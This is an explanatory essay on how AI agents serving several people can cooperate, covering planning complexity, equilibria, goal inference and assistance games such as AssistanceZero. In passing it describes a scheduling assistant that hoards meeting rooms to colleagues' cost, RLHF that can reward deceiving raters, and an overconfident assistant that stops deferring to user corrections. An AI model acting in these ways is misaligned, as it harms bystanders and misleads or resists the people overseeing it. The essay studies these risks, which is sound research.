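# Cooperation among AI agents whose actions affect several people

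## The problem: several agents, several people, one environment

An AI agent is a program that observes an environment and chooses actions in it without step-by-step human direction. When several agents work in one environment, each agent's actions change what the others can do and what happens to people, including some who have no agent of their own. Cooperation means choosing the agents' actions together so that the outcome is good for the people it affects. This is hard to calculate because the number of possible plans grows quickly. It also requires judgement, because people's interests conflict and designers must decide whose interests count.

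Such situations already occur. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gives the examples of researchers whose agents share a limited computing budget and patients whose agents book through the same reservation system. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange its own work. The assistant can cause this problem without ill intent or any information about the manager's colleagues.

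### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from numerical feedback. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines an agent as "an entity that perceives and acts", which includes people, companies and thermostats as well as software. An estate agent always has a client, but in AI the word "agent" doesn't imply acting for someone else, as Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The person an agent works for therefore needs a separate name.

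The environment is everything outside the agent that it can observe or affect. For the scheduling assistant, that means the office calendar, the rooms and the colleagues who need them. The state is the full condition of the environment at one moment, including which rooms are free, who has booked the others and who still needs one. An action is anything the agent can do to change the state, such as reserving a room.

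An observation is the information about the state that reaches the agent. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a list of some or all of the state's features. A scheduling assistant, for example, might receive the bookings without the reasons for them. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does after each thing it may have observed, such as "reserve the large room whenever it is free on a Monday". A reward is a number that scores the result of an action. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes a cycle in which the agent observes a state and picks an action by its policy, then the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Designers choose the reward, which may be a good or poor match for what a person wants.

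Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, describe much the same loop as act, observe, update, decide. They add that models of individual agents traditionally treated everyone else, both people and programs, as part of the environment. An agent modelled this way might predict a colleague's behaviour, but it would not represent the colleague as having beliefs or plans. This simplification fails when the others also make choices, because the next state then depends on all the agents' actions together, and a policy that does well alongside some agents may do badly alongside others. The policies therefore need to be evaluated together, as a joint plan that chooses one for each agent.

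A user is a person an agent acts for, called a "principal" in much of the literature. A bystander is a person an agent's actions affect but whom the agent does not act for. Both words describe a relation to a particular agent, so one person can be the user of one agent and a bystander to others.

### Four arrangements

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) sort cases by whether one person or several delegate a task and whether one AI system or several receive it, which gives four arrangements.

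When one agent serves one person, such as an assistant that answers that person's mail, it has to find out what the person wants and do it. When one agent serves many people, it makes every decision itself, so there are no other agents to conflict with, but it has to trade one person's wishes against another's. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies this case, with people whose preferences may differ widely. When many agents serve one person, such as a team of coding agents building a program for one customer, they may interfere with each other or duplicate work, but the customer's wishes provide a single standard for judging any joint plan.

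Cooperation is hardest when many agents serve many people, because the agents must coordinate their actions while the people disagree about what those actions should achieve. Critch and Krueger give the example of two self-driving cars that meet on the road, each with a passenger. Each car has to protect its own passenger and still respect the other vehicle. What one car should do depends on what the other will do, which depends on where the other passenger is going and on choices the other car's manufacturer made. Nobody is in charge of both cars, and Gal and Grosz observe that they aren't a team either, because a vehicle shares no overall destination with the drivers and pedestrians around it. Critch and Krueger add a difficulty that the simpler arrangements lack: a person may need to understand an AI system that belongs to someone else, and the owner has a claim to privacy.

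*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls the relation between an agent and its user "vertical", since the user has priority over the agent, and coordination among several users "horizontal". Making each agent perfectly loyal to its user solves the vertical problem but can leave the horizontal one unsolved.

Critch and Krueger argue that success in making single agents reliably serve single people would itself lead to situations with several agents and several people. Outsiders would want a share in controlling any powerful system, its creators might disagree about how to use it, and its makers and their rivals would have reasons to sell or copy it. Critch and Krueger leave open how much technical preparation this calls for. As a hopeful precedent they cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which countries signed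 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. They also cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which grew out of the trading algorithms of competing parties. The crash seems the closer parallel, because the harm came from the interaction of programs that each served an owner, and there was far less time to respond.

### A shared computer

Suppose three people share a computer that has 10 units of time available. Ana's job needs 6 units and is worth 9 to her. Ben's needs 5 and is worth 8 to him, and Chi's needs 5 and is worth 7 to her. An unfinished job is worth nothing. Each person has a delegate, an agent that acts only for that person.

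If the delegates split the time equally, which looks fair, each job gets three and a third units, none finishes, and the total value is 0. If each delegate instead starts its user's job as soon as enough time is free, the total depends on which delegate moves first. If Ana's delegate does, it takes 6 units, the remaining 4 are too few for either of the other jobs, and the total is 9. If Ben's or Chi's delegate does, Ana's job no longer fits but the other 5-unit job does, and the total is 15.

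The best joint plan for the three users runs Ben's and Chi's jobs and leaves Ana with nothing. A fourth person, Dee, is a bystander to all three delegates. She loses 7 if two jobs run (from noise in the next room, say) and nothing if only one does. The table lists every set of one or more jobs that fits into the 10 units.

| Jobs that run | Time used | Ana | Ben | Chi | Total for the three users | Dee | Total with Dee |
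|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ben's | 5 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Chi's | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Ben's and Chi's | 10 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 15 | −7 | 8 |

Once Dee counts, the plan that was best by a wide margin drops to 8, and running Ana's job alone wins with 9.

The users' interests are partly shared and partly opposed, which Dafoe and colleagues call mixed motives. All three users can agree that the equal split is useless, since any plan in the table gives at least one of them more and none of them less. But they can't choose among those plans just by trying to avoid waste, because switching from Ana's job to Ben's and Chi's helps two people and leaves Ana with nothing.

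### Three separate difficulties

**Finding the joint plan.** Three jobs allow eight combinations, few enough to check by hand. Twenty jobs allow more than a million, even without considering timing or what each agent can observe. Shortcuts can fail even with three jobs. Taking the most valuable job first means choosing Ana's, for a total of 9, when Ben's and Chi's together would yield 15. Ranking the jobs by value per unit of time finds the better plan, because Ben's ranks first (1.6, against 1.5 for Ana's and 1.4 for Chi's) and leaves room for Chi's. But if Ana's job were worth 10 instead of 9, it would rank first, and the total would be 10 instead of 15. All these methods assume that someone knows every number, and separate delegates usually don't.

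**Knowing what people want.** The example gives the values 9, 8 and 7. In practice an agent has to infer them from requests and behaviour, or ask, and people may answer strategically. If Ana says her job is worth 16 and a planner believes her, she gets the machine. Dee's loss needs the most care of the four numbers. Running two jobs is better than running one as long as that loss is below 6, so an agent that estimated it at 5 when it was really 7 would choose the wrong plan. No delegate in the example has Dee as a user, so none has an instruction to find out how large the loss is.

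**Deciding whose interests count.** Even when every number is known and every plan has been computed, the best choice depends on whose interests are counted. Ana's delegate, counting only Ana, would run her job. A planner counting the three users equally would run Ben's and Chi's jobs. A planner counting all four people equally would run Ana's job, agreeing with her delegate only by coincidence. A planner could also count Dee's interests less than the users', giving each user a weight of 1 and Dee a weight of *w*. Nothing about the computer or the jobs determines *w*, but it can change the decision. Running Ben's and Chi's jobs scores 15 − 7*w* and running Ana's scores 9, so the planner would choose Ana's job once *w* exceeds 6/7, or about 0.86.

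Adding up the values is a choice, because it assumes that one unit of value to Ana equals one unit to Dee. Russell lists how to make such comparisons between people as an open question for machines whose actions affect more than one person. He also lists how to handle the preferences of evil people and desires about one's standing relative to others. Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* likewise separates satisfying many people's preferences from understanding the preferences of real people, and ties the first problem to the old question of how a moral person or government should act.

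The three difficulties need different remedies. A faster planner doesn't help Dee if the calculation leaves out Dee's loss, and even a perfect survey of everyone's wishes doesn't determine the value of *w*.

### Where the question came from

Two lines of research led to the study of this problem, and each had set aside part of it. The older one is the study of multi-agent systems. According to Dafoe and colleagues, researchers in the 1970s and 1980s used computers to simulate groups of interacting agents. In the 1990s and early 2000s they widened their focus to problems that naturally involve many parties, such as auctions, disaster response and the management of shared resources, and later to agents that learn to communicate and collaborate. Kraus argued in 1997 for studying mixed motives as well as shared goals. For a long time, though, machine learning researchers focused more on games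 such as chess and Go, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Dafoe and colleagues found that 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. They also say that the field they propose, Cooperative AI, takes the agents' basic preferences as given, which mostly leaves the question of whether an agent has understood its user correctly to other researchers.

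Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, usually started with a single person. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), founded in 2016 at the University of California, Berkeley, built much of its work on the assistance game, a formal model in which an agent helps a person whose goals it does not know at the start. Writing for the centre in *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) said that the version with one human and one robot had yielded many insights, and could even represent humanity and its machines if each is treated as a single block. He wrote that "additional complications" arise with many humans and many machines. Philosophers and social scientists had studied how to decide for many people for millennia, while handling many robots mattered most when separate designers had built them and nothing guaranteed that they would cooperate. In its plans, the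 centre identified the risk that AI systems serving different groups of people, such as the shareholders of different companies, might interact in ways nobody foresaw. Russell (2022), in *Progress Report*, repeated the passage on complications word for word. Three years later, Yang and colleagues wrote that alignment research had largely focused on a single agent serving a single user in isolation.

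### Four rival answers

Researchers and designers have four broad approaches to choose from. The first is to have every agent model each person its actions affect, including Dee, and choose its actions based on what all of them want. The second is to replace the delegates with a coordinator, a single agent that receives every user's request and acts for all of them. The third is to keep a separate delegate for each person and rely on the delegates to argue for their users and negotiate an agreement. The fourth is to rely on conventions, which are rules of conduct that agents follow without working out each other's aims each time. For example, agents might draw lots for a place in the queue and start a job only if it fits, which would give Ana the computer one time in three.

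## How the cost of planning grows with agents and people

A four-row table was enough to choose which jobs to run on the shared computer because one planner knew every number and decided once. Agents usually make many decisions in a row, and each agent sees only part of its environment. Computer scientists use four formal models, each more general than the one before, to study how much harder this makes planning.

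### Four formal models

The simplest model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which one agent sees the whole state. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as a set of states, the actions available in each, a table of probabilities for the next state, a reward for each action in each state and a number of steps. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. The number of policies may be vast, but a planner can avoid comparing them all by working backwards. It finds the best action in each state at the last step, uses those results to find the best action one step earlier, and continues back to the first step. The problem therefore belongs to P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some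 fixed power, such as the square or cube, of the length of the problem's description.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent's observations may leave it uncertain about the state. Earlier observations can help it judge the state, so its policy has to give an action for every possible history of observations. Planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Nobody has proved that these problems need more than polynomial time, but the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case, so each small addition to the problem can multiply the running time.

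In a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), several agents share one reward, but each receives its own observations and follows its own policy. This model would fit the delegates on the shared computer if their users had agreed to maximise the total value of the finished jobs. A single planner can work out all the policies in advance, with full knowledge of the probabilities and rewards, and the agents then carry them out separately.

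In a partially observable stochastic game, each agent has its own reward, so Ana's delegate would receive 9 if Ana's job finished and nothing for anyone else's. If all the rewards are the same, the game is a Dec-POMDP (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). Neither model determines whose interests the rewards include. Designers could subtract Dee's loss from the shared reward, which might change the best joint plan but would leave the problem in the same complexity class.

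### Counting the joint plans

Suppose an agent has 2 possible actions, receives one of 2 possible observations after each action, and acts 4 times. It makes its first choice before observing anything. There are 2 possible observation histories by its second choice, 4 by its third and 8 by its fourth. A policy must specify an action for each of these 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 decision points, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 policies. Any policy for one agent can be combined with any policy for another, so two such agents have about 1.1 billion joint policies and three have about 3.5 × 10¹³.

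| Steps | Decision points per agent | Policies for one agent | Joint plans for two agents | Joint plans for three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 | 2.1 million |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | 1.1 billion | 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| 5 | 31 | 2.1 billion | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9.9 × 10²⁷ |

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general formula for the number of joint plans. With *o* possible observations (at least 2) and *h* steps, each agent has D = (oʰ − 1)/(o − 1) decision points. With *a* actions and *n* agents, the number of joint plans is *a* raised to the power *n* × D. This exponent grows linearly with the number of agents but exponentially with the number of steps, so adding a step can increase the number of plans more than adding an agent. For example, with two actions, two observations, two agents and four steps,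 adding a third agent multiplies the number of plans by about 33,000, while adding a fifth step multiplies it by about 4 billion.

People add to the computation that planning requires even if they have no agent, because what each person wants is part of the state and agents can't observe it directly. If each of four people might have any of 10 aims, there are 10,000 combinations to consider, and inferring the right one takes computation in addition to planning.

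An MDP has too many policies to list and is still in P, so a large number of policies doesn't prove that a problem is hard. A Dec-POMDP is harder because a planner working backwards can't settle one decision at a time, as it can in an MDP. What Ana's delegate should do after a given history depends on what Ben's delegate will do, which depends on observations that Ana's delegate hasn't seen. The same is true for Ben's delegate, so the planner can't finish either policy before starting on the other.

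### What Bernstein and colleagues proved

Bernstein and colleagues studied a yes-or-no version of the problem, which is to decide whether any joint plan earns at least a given total reward. They proved that for two or more agents this is complete for NEXP, the class of problems in which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Because P and NEXP are provably different, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP. They add that exact methods will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case, which means that the exponent itself grows exponentially, but this claim depends on an unproven assumption.

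The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to fill a square grid with tiles when only certain kinds may sit side by side or one above the other, and a particular kind must go in the top left corner. This puzzle is NEXP-complete because a short description can specify an enormous grid. In the planning problem, the environment picks two positions at random and reveals one to each agent, one bit at a time. Each agent then names a tile for its position. The team loses a point if the positions are the same and the tiles differ, if the positions are adjacent and the tiles don't fit, or if an agent names the wrong tile for the corner.

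Neither agent knows which position the other received, so neither can adjust its answer to that position. The team is certain to avoid losses only if both agents follow the same correct tiling of the whole grid. Finding a perfect joint plan is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle. For a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, revealing the positions takes only 40 steps, but the policies must give consistent answers for more than a million squares.

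The difficulty remains even if the agents' combined observations reveal the whole state. Bernstein and colleagues showed this by adding a third agent that sees everything but has only one action, which affects nothing. The other two agents still have no more information than before. If the task has no fixed end, no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs, and this is already true for a single agent with partial observations.

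### Easier special cases

Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, looked for conditions that make the problem easier. The most important is independence, which they illustrate with robots that move separately. Each robot's location depends only on its own moves, and its observations don't depend on the other robot. If the robots' combined observations also reveal the full state, each robot needs to know only its current location and the time, not how it got there. With 2 locations, 2 actions and 4 steps, this reduces each robot's policy from 15 decision points to 8, and the number of joint plans for two robots from 1.1 billion to 65,536.

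The problem is then NP-complete. NP is the class of problems in which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer. If the robots also have a single goal, such as meeting at a lander, and every move carries the same penalty, the problem drops to P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, because each robot can plan its own quickest route. Goldman and Zilberstein found that without independence, the problem stays NEXP-complete even when the robots have a goal.

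These conditions rule out much of what makes cooperation among delegates difficult. On the shared computer, whether Ben's job can start depends on whether Ana's delegate has already taken 6 units. Bookings for a scarce meeting room depend on each other in the same way. The easier cases fit agents that work on separate parts of a job and combine the results at the end.

Designers can also restrict agents to policies that respond only to the latest observation. Goldsmith and Mundhenk showed in *Competition Adds Complexity* that the cooperative problem becomes NP-complete under this restriction. With 2 observations and 2 actions, each agent has 4 policies, so two agents have 16 joint plans. The best of these may be much worse than the best of the 1.1 billion unrestricted ones, because an agent without memory can't combine observations from different times.

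### Conflicting goals

Giving the agents different rewards doesn't by itself make planning harder. Goldsmith and Mundhenk call a problem cooperative if a planner chooses every agent's policy and wants every agent to end up with a positive reward. This problem is NEXP-complete, just as it is when the agents share a reward. Planning gets harder when some agents may work against the plan. Goldsmith and Mundhenk also considered two teams of at least two agents each, and asked whether one team has policies under which all its members gain, whatever the other team does. This problem is complete for a higher class, NEXP with an oracle for NP, where the oracle gives instant answers to NP questions. The planner has to find good policies for one team and also confirm that no reply from the other team defeats them.

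Assuming the worst of the other team suits poker better than office scheduling, where Ben's delegate has no reason to harm Ana and only wants Ben's job to run. When motives are mixed like this, researchers more often look for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no party gains by changing only its own. In a Nash equilibrium, each party chooses separately, and each policy is the best reply to the others. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action at random and tells each party its part, and everyone does best by following the advice. On the shared computer, a mediator could toss a coin to decide whether to run Ana's job or both Ben's and Chi's. A delegate told to wait would gain nothing by disobeying, because the jobs already running would leave too little time for its own. The expected total is 12, halfway between 9 and 15.

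Finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for PPAD, a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. The standard picture is an enormous network of one-way paths that never branch or merge. A path with one end must have another, but getting there may take exponentially many steps. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) credits the completeness result, which holds even for two players, to Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou and also to Chen, Deng and Teng. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) explains that if PPAD problems are harder than those in P, as most researchers believe, every polynomial-time method fails to find even a close approximation in infinitely many two-player games.

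Correlated equilibria are easier to find, at least in small games. If a table lists every player's options and the resulting rewards, a computer can find a correlated equilibrium by solving a set of linear inequalities, in time polynomial in the size of the table. But when agents act repeatedly, each option is a whole policy, so the table for two agents in the four-step example has 1.1 billion cells.

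The advantage can disappear in games with too many options to list. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves that in one broad family of such games, approximate correlated equilibria are as hard to find as Nash equilibria. The paper leaves the question open for games that unfold over several turns with hidden information, which most resemble the delegates' situation. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) reports an efficient method for games in which all the players can see the state, provided that the game has a fixed end and a fixed number of players.

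Finding an equilibrium in an endless game can be hard even when nothing is hidden from the players. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) shows that when policies depend only on the current state, the problem is PPAD-hard with just two players, even for a weaker equilibrium in which players decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing its advice. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that it remains PPAD-hard when only one of the two players can influence the next state.

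An equilibrium may also be a poor outcome. If Ana's job is running, no delegate can gain by changing its own action, and the same is true if Ben's and Chi's jobs are running. Both cases are equilibria, but the users' total is 9 in the first and 15 in the second. An algorithm guaranteed only to find an equilibrium could return either.

### What communication changes

If agents could share every observation instantly and freely, the team could act as one decision-maker. When the combined observations reveal the state, the problem becomes an MDP, which is in P, as Goldman and Zilberstein note. Otherwise, it becomes a POMDP. A coordinator that receives everyone's information faces the same single-agent problem from the start.

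Even then, the MDP's table grows exponentially with the number of agents, and planning time is polynomial in the table's size. Twenty agents with 2 actions each have more than a million joint actions at every step, and the table has to cover them all. Ties between joint actions can also cause problems. Garrido-Merchán observes that treating the team as one decision-maker gives the right value for the best joint action but doesn't specify which of the tied options each agent will pick. If the agents choose independently, they may carry out parts of different plans.

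Communicating usually uses bandwidth, takes work or risks revealing information to competitors. Goldman and Zilberstein therefore studied agents that lose some reward with each exchange and must decide when to communicate. They found that allowing communication did not change the worst-case difficulty of planning in the classes of problems they studied, because messages may reduce the reward more than they help. The planner then still has to solve the original problem of coordinating agents that stay silent.

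This result has little bearing on agents that can easily exchange text, whose situation may be closer to free sharing. It also assumes that the agents have a common goal. Ana's delegate could send any number of free messages claiming that her job is worth 16, but without a common goal, the other delegates would have no reason to believe them.

Planning can also become easier when agents share only some of their information. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) shows that with certain patterns of sharing and some further assumptions, a computer can find approximate equilibria in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

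### From the theorems to practice

These theorems concern the worst case, so they don't establish that agents serving many people can't plan together and must rely on something simpler. The tiling problem is an extreme example, since success depends on a million answers all fitting together. In an office, most bookings have nothing to do with each other. People also act on partial information about one another, and they manage to share meeting rooms without finding the best possible joint plan.

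The theorems also describe how cost grows, which may not matter at the sizes people care about. Two agents with three steps have 16,384 joint plans, and a laptop can check them all almost instantly. Similarly, an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly may be no faster on any input a computer could store. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that many results about computational difficulty rely on, with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than an exponential. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The theorem that Dec-POMDPs have no polynomial-time algorithm doesn't depend on the hypothesis, so even a correct refutation wouldn't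 affect it.

Settling for a nearly optimal joint plan doesn't generally make planning easier if the planner has to guarantee how close the plan is to optimal. *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003) shows that some of the limits on coordination remain even with approximation, and Goldman and Zilberstein cite it for the result that approximating the best joint plan is still a NEXP problem. Simple policies don't avoid the difficulty either. For a single agent without memory, *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that getting within a guaranteed distance of the best policy takes more than polynomial time unless P equals NP.

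Approximate equilibria can be hard to find too. Some hardness results for endless games apply at a fixed, coarse level of accuracy only if a conjecture about PPAD is true. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a manuscript by OpenAI's model on this conjecture, but Anagnostides and colleagues won't treat it as a theorem until human experts have verified the proof. However, Anagnostides and colleagues describe methods that find approximate correlated equilibria in polynomial time for any fixed accuracy, although the time rises exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

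None of this rules out methods that usually work well but guarantee little. Goldman and Zilberstein describe one that searches for a joint plan that no single agent can improve by changing its own policy. On the shared computer, that search could stop at Ana's job and miss the better plan, because reaching it takes several changes at once. Researchers would need experiments, not complexity theory, to find out how often this happens in real tasks.

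All these results assume that the planner already knows the probabilities and rewards. If it has to learn them by trial and error, the number of trials it needs must be counted separately. *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Foster, Foster and colleagues, 2023) shows that finding this number for several agents is equivalent to finding it for a single agent that never sees its own rewards. The paper also identifies conditions under which a team avoids the "curse of multiple agents", the rapid growth in trials as the team gets larger. Its lower limits on the number of trials apply even when one algorithm controls every agent and communication is unlimited, so dividing the learning among separate delegates can't reduce the number below them.

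## The view that agents should model each person affected

The first of the four answers is to give each agent a human model, a representation of what a person wants, believes and will do, for every person its actions affect. An agent can't reliably help people without knowing what they want, or reliably keep out of their way without predicting what they will do. On the shared computer, for example, no agent could tell which plan was best for everyone without an estimate of Dee's loss.

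Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, argue that modelling the other parties is essential for good collaboration when there is no agreed way to communicate or coordinate. The simpler alternative is to treat everyone else as random noise in the environment. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, use a game to illustrate what an agent loses by doing this. An agent faces two doors. It gains 10 if it opens the one hiding a prize and loses 100 if it opens the one hiding a tiger. It can also listen for a growl before choosing, which loses it 1 each time, and it hears the correct side 85% of the time. After two growls from the same side, it can be 97% sure where the tiger is, and opening the other door gains it 6.7 on average.

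Now suppose that a second player may open a door at any time, which makes the tiger's position random again. If the agent treats this as noise, with a 20% chance of an opened door each turn, it is 95% sure after the same two growls, and the value of opening falls to 4.8. If it could work out that the other player was still listening, it would know that the tiger hadn't moved, and the value would return to 6.7. The noise assumption also prevents the agent from learning, because the 20% stays the same however long the two play together.

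### Inferring goals from actions

The usual way to model a person from their behaviour is inverse planning. The agent calculates how the person would act under each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the goals that fit what the person did. A goal's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability of the observed action under that goal.

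Suppose a delivery robot sees Dee in a corridor, with the kitchen to her left and the printer to her right. She usually goes to the printer, so the robot starts at 80% for the printer and 20% for the kitchen. Then she steps left. To update its estimate, the robot needs the probability of that step under each goal. In a common formula, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q measures how good the action is for the goal and β measures how consistently people choose the best action. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) set β to 1.3 for simulated cooks in *Too Many Cooks*. With that value, if Dee wants the kitchen, she is exp(2.6), or about 13.5, times as likely to step left as right, because a step left leaves her two steps closer than a step right would.

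| | Kitchen | Printer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before she moves | 20% | 80% |
| Probability of a step left under this goal | 93% | 7% |
| The two multiplied | 0.186 | 0.055 |
| Probability after one step left | 77% | 23% |
| Probability after two steps left | 98% | 2% |

The result depends on β. If β is 0, Dee is equally likely to go either way whatever she wants, so the robot learns nothing from watching her. If β is very large, the robot becomes almost certain of her goal after one step, and it will misread her if she only moved left to let somebody pass. The robot's list of possible goals must also include Dee's actual goal. If she is heading for the stairs and the list contains only the kitchen and the printer, the robot may become almost certain of a wrong answer.

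### Helping one person whose goal is hidden

Inverse planning provides a guess about a person's goal, and the assistance game describes how an agent should use that guess. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) explains that in this game the person and the assistant receive the same reward, but at the start only the person knows what it depends on.

The assistant has a reason to ask when it is unsure what its user wants. Suppose it is 60% sure that the user wants the large meeting room and not the small one. The right booking is worth 10, the wrong one is worth −10, and asking subtracts 1 because it interrupts the user. Booking the large room without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, while asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The assistant does better by asking unless it is more than 95% sure which room the user wants.

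Uncertainty also gives the assistant a reason to defer. If the user cancels the booking, an uncertain assistant can treat this as evidence that the booking was wrong. An assistant that began with a probability of 100% for the large room can't, because it gave every other goal a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. It would have no reason not to book the large room again. An uncertain assistant has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain, so one with a bad model of humans may stop deferring while it is still wrong.

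Laidlaw and colleagues contrast assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's responses and training favours the kind they rate highly. Raters can be fooled, so training may reward deception. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's real goal, which removes that incentive. However, somebody still has to supply the real goals during training, which is easy in a game with a known target but much harder for most of the things people ask an assistant to do.

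Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, studied how hard it is to find the best policy for helping one person. In their model, the assistant sees everything except the person's goal, which never changes, and knows how the person behaves under each possible goal. They proved that the problem is still PSPACE-complete, as hard as POMDP planning in general, even if the environment has no randomness. They note that removing the randomness from an ordinary POMDP lowers the difficulty to NP-complete. It doesn't help here because the person may still act randomly, and that behaviour can reproduce the randomness of any POMDP.

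The hard cases are odd ones in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Fern and Tadepalli therefore assumed that the person is competent alone, accepts any help that suits the goal, and loses nothing by ignoring help that doesn't. Opening doors for someone walking through a building roughly fits these assumptions. Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete, but a simple policy does well. At each step, the assistant offers the action that suits the largest share of the goals still possible, weighted by their initial probabilities.

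Each rejected offer removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the offered action suited goals with at least half of that probability, the rejection rules those goals out. If it suited goals with less than half, so did every other action, including the one the person took instead, and only goals that fit the person's action remain. With 1,024 equally likely goals, the assistant can therefore make at most 10 wrong offers. If some goals are more likely than others, the expected number is lower. Fern and Tadepalli also describe a case with 1,024 goals in which every policy makes at least 5 wrong offers on average.

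### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with small sets of goals, usually fewer than 20. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the blueprint. There are more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any given moment.

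Assistants trained with a standard reinforcement learning method built only 0% to 7% of the house, apparently because most of their early guesses were wrong and they learned to do very little. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next, and the program uses these predictions to search possible sequences of actions.

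Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with an assistant that learned by imitation, first from simulated builders and then from recordings of a human helper. They tested both assistants with a simulated person and then with 16 real participants, who rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Building actions by the simulated person | Participants' rating |
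|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Trained by imitation | 3% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

The real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a person broke one block of a wall that was too tall, it removed the other extra blocks.

The experiment is good evidence that an assistant can help even when the number of possible goals is very large. If all 10⁴⁰⁰ houses were equally likely, Fern and Tadepalli's guarantee would allow about 1,300 wrong offers, far more than the number of actions the job takes. But real houses have regular walls and roofs, so a few blocks reveal a lot about the rest. A person's plans for the week may have less structure than a house, and the person has no blueprint for them.

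The human models had to be designed as carefully as the assistant, and Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight of them. The two that assumed people act more or less optimally predicted real builders badly and produced the worst assistants. Models that copied recorded behaviour predicted people better but built too slowly. The best assistants came from human models that combined imitation with planning, using only 18 recorded sessions from five people. Inverse planning often also assumes near-optimal behaviour, and that assumption failed here in a simple task with a goal in plain view.

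### What several people add

If ten people each have five possible goals, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations of goals. An agent that keeps a probability for each combination has to update almost ten million numbers whenever somebody acts. If the people's goals and actions are independent, it can instead keep five probabilities for each person, 50 in all, and multiply them to find the probability of any combination.

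This shortcut fails when people interact. Suppose Ben and Chi are each equally likely to be in Room A or Room B. If they choose independently, Room A is empty 25% of the time. If they are meeting each other, it is empty 50% of the time. Each person's separate probabilities are the same in both cases, so a cleaning robot that stored only those probabilities would plan badly.

Goals that start out independent can also become linked through what the agent observes. Suppose only Ana and Ben might want the large room, and the agent finds that one of them has booked it. From then on, any evidence that Ana doesn't want the room makes it more likely that Ben does. The agent can't record this link in two separate lists.

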